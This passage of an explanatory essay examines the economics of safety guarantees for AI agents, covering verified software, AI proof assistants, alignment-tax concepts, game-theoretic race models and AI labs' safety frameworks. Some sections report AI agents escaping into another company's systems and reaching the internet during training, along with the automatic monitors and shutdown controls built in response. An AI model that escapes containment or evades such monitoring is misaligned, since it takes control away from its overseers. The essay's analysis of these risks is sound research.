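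Companies that use WebAssembly, a format for running untrusted code safely, need fast code and can't accept the overhead of a verified compiler, according to a *Research statement* by the developer of VeriWasm. VeriWasm, a security tool for WebAssembly, leaves the fast compiler unchanged and checks each program the compiler produces. This approach can provide a guarantee with little loss of speed when checking an answer is much easier than proving that the method always gives right answers.

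Regulators have held adoption back too. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describe a deadlock in which companies won't invest without a market, the market won't grow unless regulators require verification, and regulators won't require it until the tools are mature. The draft European security standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification at first, so the maker of a verified kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. The drafters have since accepted three proposals to include formal verification, but the standard isn't finished.

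Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist of a company that sells an operating system built on seL4, blames the field itself for most of the remaining obstacles, including a history of overpromising and tools that are painful to use. This fits Amazon's experience with TLA+, where the method worked but many programmers couldn't use it productively.

### How AI has changed the price

A proof checker applies the same test whoever wrote the proof, so a developer can accept a proof from an AI system without trusting the system. Lean, a widely used checker, is also a programming language. Its users include AWS, Google and Microsoft, according to a June 2026 talk about Lean. The talk also describes an earlier problem at Microsoft, where small edits to a program often broke automated proofs. If AI can repair such proofs cheaply, the cost of changing verified software will fall along with the cost of the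 first proof.

AI systems can already do much of this work. In 2026, the best system proved about 78% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4's proofs. AI provers also do well at competition mathematics. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) cites two examples: Aristotle, which performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Aleph, which scored 99.4% on a set of problems from a university competition.

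Evidence from ordinary software is thinner. Klaus and colleagues used both provers to help verify cryptographic code that companies run in production. In February 2026, Aleph completed the proofs of two theorems about the limits on one function's output. Aleph did well on routine steps, such as working through each branch of an "if" statement. People still had to find the invariants for loops, choose what to assume about outside software, and write the specifications.

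Two theorems are a very small sample, and Klaus and colleagues expected the division of work to shift. Invariants accounted for 80% of the effort in the larger stage of the seL4 proof, so proofs will take much less effort if AI learns to find invariants reliably.

A competition problem comes with an exact statement, so a checked proof solves it, but there is no agreed specification of what an email agent should do. Heiser points out that people's expectations of a program are informal, so no proof can show that a specification captures all of them. AI can draft a specification, as Brooker and Desai hope, but somebody still has to decide whether it is right.

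*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, reports that Claude's proofs were sound and that the engineers never caught it taking shortcuts. But the trusted base contained mistakes, and at least one made a theorem weaker than intended. The company found most of the problems only after building its own tool for reviewing the work, and it now recommends that people write the trusted base by hand. Moon and Varshney's blank field caused a similar failure by making a safety rule apply to an empty list.

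The AWS project gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save. The engineers spent equal effort on writing the specification, code and proof; building a compiler to turn the result into readable Java; and testing. If AI had done all of the first part instantly, the project would still have taken about two years and eight months instead of four years. AI could also have written much of the compiler. But the engineers compared the two engines on live traffic throughout 2023, and faster proofs would not have shortened the wait for rare requests.

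### What the email developer should expect

Suppose the agent's policy engine has 2,000 lines of code. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, the proof would take about 2.5 person-years. If effort instead grows with the square of the size, it would take about 0.6 person-years. If a person-year costs a hypothetical $200,000 and the agent performs 1.2 million tasks a year for three years, the proof adds between $0.03 and $0.14 per task to the earlier price of $0.30. These rates come from 2009, so AI should lower the cost.

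The developer should keep a separate budget for the specification. AWS could compare its new engine with an old one that customers already relied on, but a new email agent has no earlier version to compare against. The closest substitute is a large set of real requests, with a person's judgement on whether the agent should have allowed each one. Collecting those judgements costs money however cheap proofs become, and the developer needs to repeat some of the work whenever the product changes.

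Proving the policy engine correct won't itself let the agent finish more tasks, because a correct engine still blocks whatever the policy forbids. But Amazon's engineers became bolder once they could check their changes, and the email developer might likewise become more willing to try finer policies. A simple policy that blocks every message containing untrusted text is easy to get right by hand. A finer policy that allows a date or an amount from a stranger's invoice under certain conditions recovers some of the lost tasks, but has more ways to go wrong. If proofs took little work, the developer could try such exceptions one at a time and keep only those that provably preserve the guarantee.

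## Allow for competitors who do not pay

Suppose the email developer has decided that its guarantee is worth the lost capability. A rival then launches an agent that has no guarantee but costs less and finishes more tasks. If enough customers switch, the developer may drop its guarantee, even though both companies would be better off if both had one.

### Kinds of safety tax

Researchers discuss this problem in terms of the safety tax, or alignment tax. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* lists a 2017 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that aligning an advanced AI adds significant development time. In his talk *AI alignment landscape*, Paul Christiano (2019) separated alignment (getting an AI system to try to do what people want) from making the system competent and from coping with its effects on society. He applied the tax only to alignment. By that definition,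 much of the cost of the email guarantee isn't an alignment tax, because the guarantee mainly protects users from outside attackers. The broader safety tax covers both alignment and this kind of protection.

According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax. Companies and governments can become willing to pay it, or researchers can make it smaller.

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

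- A performance tax is a loss in what the system can do, such as the 23 points that FIDES with its checks on lost on AgentDojo with o1.
- A development tax is the money and effort that go into making the system safe. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, was 5% to 20% of GPT-3's development cost.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3 but only about three for later models, because OpenAI could reuse data and code.

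Leike suggested measuring the performance tax by the extra computing needed to make up for the lost performance. If the safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the unsafe model, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on 10% of tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike's figure is 40% because he counts the first answer as an extra.) This measure doesn't work for the tasks that FIDES blocks.

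The tax can also change as a technology advances. A safety tax function gives, for each level of capability, the ratio of safety spending to capability spending that keeps risk within a chosen limit. The ratio eventually falls towards zero for a problem with a lasting solution, but a problem like computer security requires ongoing work.

Suppose a developer needs $100,000 of safety work after spending $1 million on capability, $4 million after spending $10 million, and $8 million after spending $100 million. The safety tax, as a share of capability spending, rises from 10% to 40% and then falls to 8%. A company that could easily afford 8% might still give up at 40%, when a rival that skips the work has its greatest advantage.

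### A market with two companies

Companies A and B sell similar email agents. Each would earn $100,000 a month if nobody paid for a guarantee and there were no leaks. The other figures are also invented:

- The guarantee costs a company $10,000 a month.
- If only one company drops it, that company takes $20,000 of profit from the other, because its agent finishes more tasks.
- Leaks from an unguarded agent cost each company $20,000, because the news makes customers distrust all email agents.

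The table shows monthly profits in thousands of dollars, with A's first:

| | B keeps the guarantee | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the guarantee | 90, 90 | 50, 100 |
| A drops it | 100, 50 | 60, 60 |

Whatever B does, A earns $10,000 more by dropping the guarantee, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore drop it and earn $60,000, although each would have earned $90,000 if both had kept it. The gain from dropping it is

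gain = k + m − h

where k is the cost saved, m is the profit won from the rival (or no longer lost to it), and h is the company's own loss from the leaks it causes. The company keeps the guarantee when this is negative. Several changes could make it negative:

| Change | k | m | h | Gain from dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Each company has to pay $15,000 to the victims of its leaks | 10 | 20 | 35 | −5 |
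| Customers care more about leaks, so fewer switch to the unguarded agent | 10 | 8 | 20 | −2 |
| A better design halves the guarantee's cost and the customers lost over it | 5 | 10 | 20 | −5 |

In the third row, customers on balance still prefer the unguarded agent, but too few switch to make dropping the guarantee worthwhile. In the last row, both k and m have to fall. If the guarantee became free to run but still blocked as many tasks, the gain would be zero, so the company would have no reason to prefer either choice. Limiting the guarantee to risky actions would reduce both k and m.

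In the game, the companies also choose only once. If they choose every month and can see each other's choices, A might keep the guarantee for as long as B does. Dropping it would then earn A an extra $10,000 in the first month and cost it $30,000 in every later month. This cooperation depends on each company being able to check what the other has deployed, and it becomes harder when new companies can enter the market.

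### Models of a race to build powerful AI

Formal models mostly study a more extreme contest in which one company wins nearly everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

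Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds x to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1. The table gives the probability of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper:

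| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Reducing enmity always lowers the risk in this model. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high.

The harmful effect of information is more doubtful. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compared the same three cases in a later model. According to the summary in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), publishing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

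Jensen and colleagues let companies buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If a company spends X_p on performance and X_s on safety, then

performance p = B × X_p^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A and B are constants, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A company's chance of winning is its share of total performance. A disaster hurts every company. When the companies are identical, more expensive computing makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

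For example, let α and β both be 0.5, and suppose cheaper computing lets a company buy four times as much for each use, which doubles its performance. If θ = 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster halve, so a 90% chance of safety falls to 82%. If θ = 0.5, the odds rise by about 40%, so the chance rises to 93%. Real companies would also change how they divide the computing, which is why Jensen and colleagues calculated the equilibria numerically.

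The result depends on θ, which has no set value in the model. For label checks, θ may be low, since a policy engine doesn't become harder to build when the language model improves. For controlling an AI model that might deceive its developers, θ could be much higher.

A small subsidy to one company can also backfire, because it may narrow the gap between that company and a rival and lead both to take more risks. A very large subsidy makes the outcome safe, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized company can be careful without falling behind. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that a discount for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than changing prices alone.

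### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players close to deploying an AI system that would give the winner total dominance. The system is worth V, deploying it costs I, and it is safe with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. If the loser gets nothing from a safe deployment, the payoffs are

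leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The player deploys once V exceeds I/π, however large D is. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

Let I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100. Players race to deploy once V exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when V exceeds 37.5. Counting the harm to both players raises that threshold to 62.5. At V = 20, leading has an expected value of −14 and following has −20, so each player prefers to lead, even though both would get 0 if neither deployed.

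The model leaves out that last option because it assumes that the rival is about to deploy and that the risk is the same whoever goes first. Tan acknowledges earlier work in which cooperation is stable if the harm from a catastrophe would exceed the first mover's gain, but replies that that work describes the time before a race begins. The conclusion that a larger disaster doesn't deter anyone therefore applies to players who already believe restraint has failed. It wouldn't apply to the email developer, whose customers suffer fewer leaks if it keeps the guarantee, whatever its rival does.

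The race gets worse when a company believes it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, the threshold in the example falls from 12.5 to zero, so the company would deploy even a worthless system to prevent the rival from going first.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to share the prize, and in the example the loser would need 40% of the value to raise the threshold to 62.5. The second is to make companies post a deposit before deployment, which Tan calculates would have to be 2D, or 200. That calculation assumes that a company loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. But Tan also writes that the company would forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. A guaranteed loss of 40 would deter an uncertified deployment just as well as a 20% chance of losing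 200, so the deposit could be much smaller than Tan calculates.

### Who gives up the computing

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra computing for safety research should be taken from serving customers or from research that makes models more capable. The model covers one regulated lab during an 18-month period of very rapid progress. The lab starts with 50% of its computing in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The model represents a rival only through a limit on delay, which lets the lab fall no more than 12 months behind its original schedule.

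Taking computing from customers reduces their service now but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing that research will free up. In the baseline, it is better to take computing only from customers if they would receive more than 63.5% of it once the research is finished. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

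Halving the capability research share delays completion by only 4.1 months, because Gan assumes that research speed depends on the square root of computing power and that its supply keeps growing. None of the main policies in the paper delays completion by more than 5.5 months, out of a permitted 12. If the rival really is a year behind, the lab could accept this delay without losing its lead.

In a model based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% if customers pay for more safety research early on. Both figures depend on that scenario, so they aren't estimates of the actual risk. The model also can't show whether competitors would respond by speeding up.

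### When safety helps a company compete

A company has no reason to cut a safeguard that customers want. OpenAI's customers mostly preferred InstructGPT to ordinary models of similar size, and testers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Leike calls this a negative performance tax. However, InstructGPT was popular because it followed instructions, and the comparison left out any loss from content restrictions.

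Some recent safety training has also reduced capability only slightly. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with synthetic stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text. On one set of test questions, the share of harmful choices fell from 45% to 9%. Average scores on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points. However, this safeguard is probabilistic, the models were small, and even a 4-point loss might matter to customers comparing products.

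The best evidence on provable guarantees comes from software. Amazon's verified authorisation engine was faster than the one it replaced, and Android's Rust code needed fewer rollbacks than its C++ code. Companies had reasons to adopt both even if their rivals didn't. A guaranteed AI agent could gain a similar advantage if customers gave it wider access than they gave competing agents, but nobody seems to have published sales figures that test this.

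A developer can also lose customers because of a guarantee. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and became more widely used. But the products differed in other ways, as Leike points out, so the comparison can't show how many users OpenAI lost because of the restrictions.

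### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some companies reserve the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor does. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

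The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception, on the reasoning that Anthropic would add little to the danger if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework said that the company's adoption of its measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

That reasoning is strongest for deliberate misuse, because a safeguard on one model prevents less harm if criminals can already get dangerous help from another company's model. It is much weaker for accidents and for attacks on a product's own users. A leak from a rival's email agent doesn't make the developer's own customers any safer, and dropping the guarantee would add new leaks. The email developer therefore shouldn't copy such a clause.

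Requiring safeguards better than the rival's also sets a weak minimum if the rival has almost none. One careless company could lead several careful ones to lower their standards. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, which would at least let outsiders see this happening, and it doesn't appear to have announced any. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may change.

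### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed its work twice in 2026. In early August, it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company has no plans to release it. On 18 August, OpenAI cited this risk and the escape of its agents into Hugging Face's systems as reasons to strengthen its safeguards. Heath (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

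The September pause, which began after an agent in training reached the internet, lasted 11 days. OpenAI said the decision to pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post.

OpenAI hasn't quantified that loss, but an upper limit is easy to estimate. If work resumed at its old speed, the company lost at most 11 days of its lead, or 3% of the year that Gan allows for a rival to catch up. Continuing safeguards may slow the company more. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing each experiment uses, a fixed supply of computing supports about 17% less research. Under Gan's square-root assumption, progress then slows by about 9%, or a month each year.

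Some of OpenAI's new controls are faster as well as stricter. 日本時事新聞 reported in November that training now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that a central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Faster controls reduce the harm from a failure and may make long pauses less necessary.

These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition always prevents a company from making sacrifices for safety. They also count somewhat against Tan's prediction that limited disasters won't slow the race, though Tan is describing a final sprint for total dominance. But OpenAI acted after serious incidents, while regulators and courts were watching. A short pause under that pressure doesn't show that a company would permanently accept a less capable product.

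### Evidence that rivalry weakens safeguards

Leike writes that companies in a highly competitive market can't accept significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces common standards, and that even a 10% performance tax might be too much. The argument from incentives is plausible, but Leike gives no sales data to support the 10% figure.

To show that rivalry caused a company to cut a guarantee, one would need to know what protection it removed, what it knew about its competitors, and what it would have done without them. The best-known cases supply only part of this:

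- In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing it had secured so far to research on aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Leike himself, had resigned. Tan cites researchers who left OpenAI and other labs because they thought commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. Their accounts are relevant evidence of motive, but they come from one side of a dispute.
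- The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Pressure from competitors could explain this, but so could better automated tests.
- The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

These cases concern research budgets, tests and teams, which a company can cut without customers noticing. None involves a provable guarantee on a product. Customers are more likely to notice a guarantee that blocks tasks, so competition might put it under more pressure. But a company that has advertised a guarantee can't easily drop it in secret.

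### Measures that make every competitor pay

If a law required both companies in the example to keep the guarantee, each would earn $90,000 instead of $60,000, and neither could take the other's customers by dropping it. Existing laws are less specific. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The California law also covers other large developers, so they too bear some of the cost of assessing and reporting risks, but it doesn't require anyone to sell an agent with a provable guarantee.

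Government access to models before release can equalise delays in the same way, but only if every serious competitor has to provide it. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company that gives officials a month for testing may fall a month behind a rival that doesn't.

Public procurement requires less legislation. Suppose a government buys only email agents that carry the guarantee, and its contracts are worth $15,000 a month in profit to each company. A company that drops the guarantee still wins $20,000 from its rival in the private market, but it loses the public contracts. Instead of gaining $10,000 overall, it loses $5,000. The procurement requirement needs to name the exact property guaranteed and the assumptions behind it, or suppliers will compete to offer the weakest guarantee that qualifies.

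Liability works well if courts can trace a leak to the company responsible and that company can pay damages. Otherwise, a new company with few assets can undercut a larger rival that has more to lose. Requiring companies to carry insurance or post a deposit would reduce that advantage.

In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel prefer tax incentives to regulation because US politicians tend to see regulation as a handicap in the race with China. They propose a credit for AI safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure products, and a way to recover tax benefits from unsafe developers. They say AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in capability than in safety. Gan cites a smaller gap at Anthropic, where safety used about 6% of research computing in one week of 2026 and other research used about 16 times as much. That figure covers only one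 week at one company, and the size of the gap depends on what counts as safety research.

In the two-company example, a credit of more than $10,000 a month for keeping the guarantee would be enough. A credit for research spending might not be enough, because a company could collect it and still sell the unguarded agent. Tying the credit to an audit, as Jensen suggests, would suit provable guarantees fairly well because an auditor can easily rerun a machine-checked proof, although checking its assumptions would take more work.

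OpenAI now argues for common rules as well, reasoning that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* describes a proposal that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each agreed level of capability, starting with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the first threshold lies or how a lab would pass the check. Until it does, companies can't estimate what the rule would cost them or whether it would cost their rivals as much.

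The email developer can't wait for such rules, but it can measure how many customers it would lose by offering the guarantee. It could offer the two versions at the same price to similar groups of new customers and compare cancellations over several months. If an extra 4% of customers leave the guaranteed version and each brings in $50 of profit a month, the loss is $2 a month for each customer who started with it. If some customers stay because of the guarantee, the developer should subtract the profit they bring in from that loss before deciding it can't afford to keep the guarantee.
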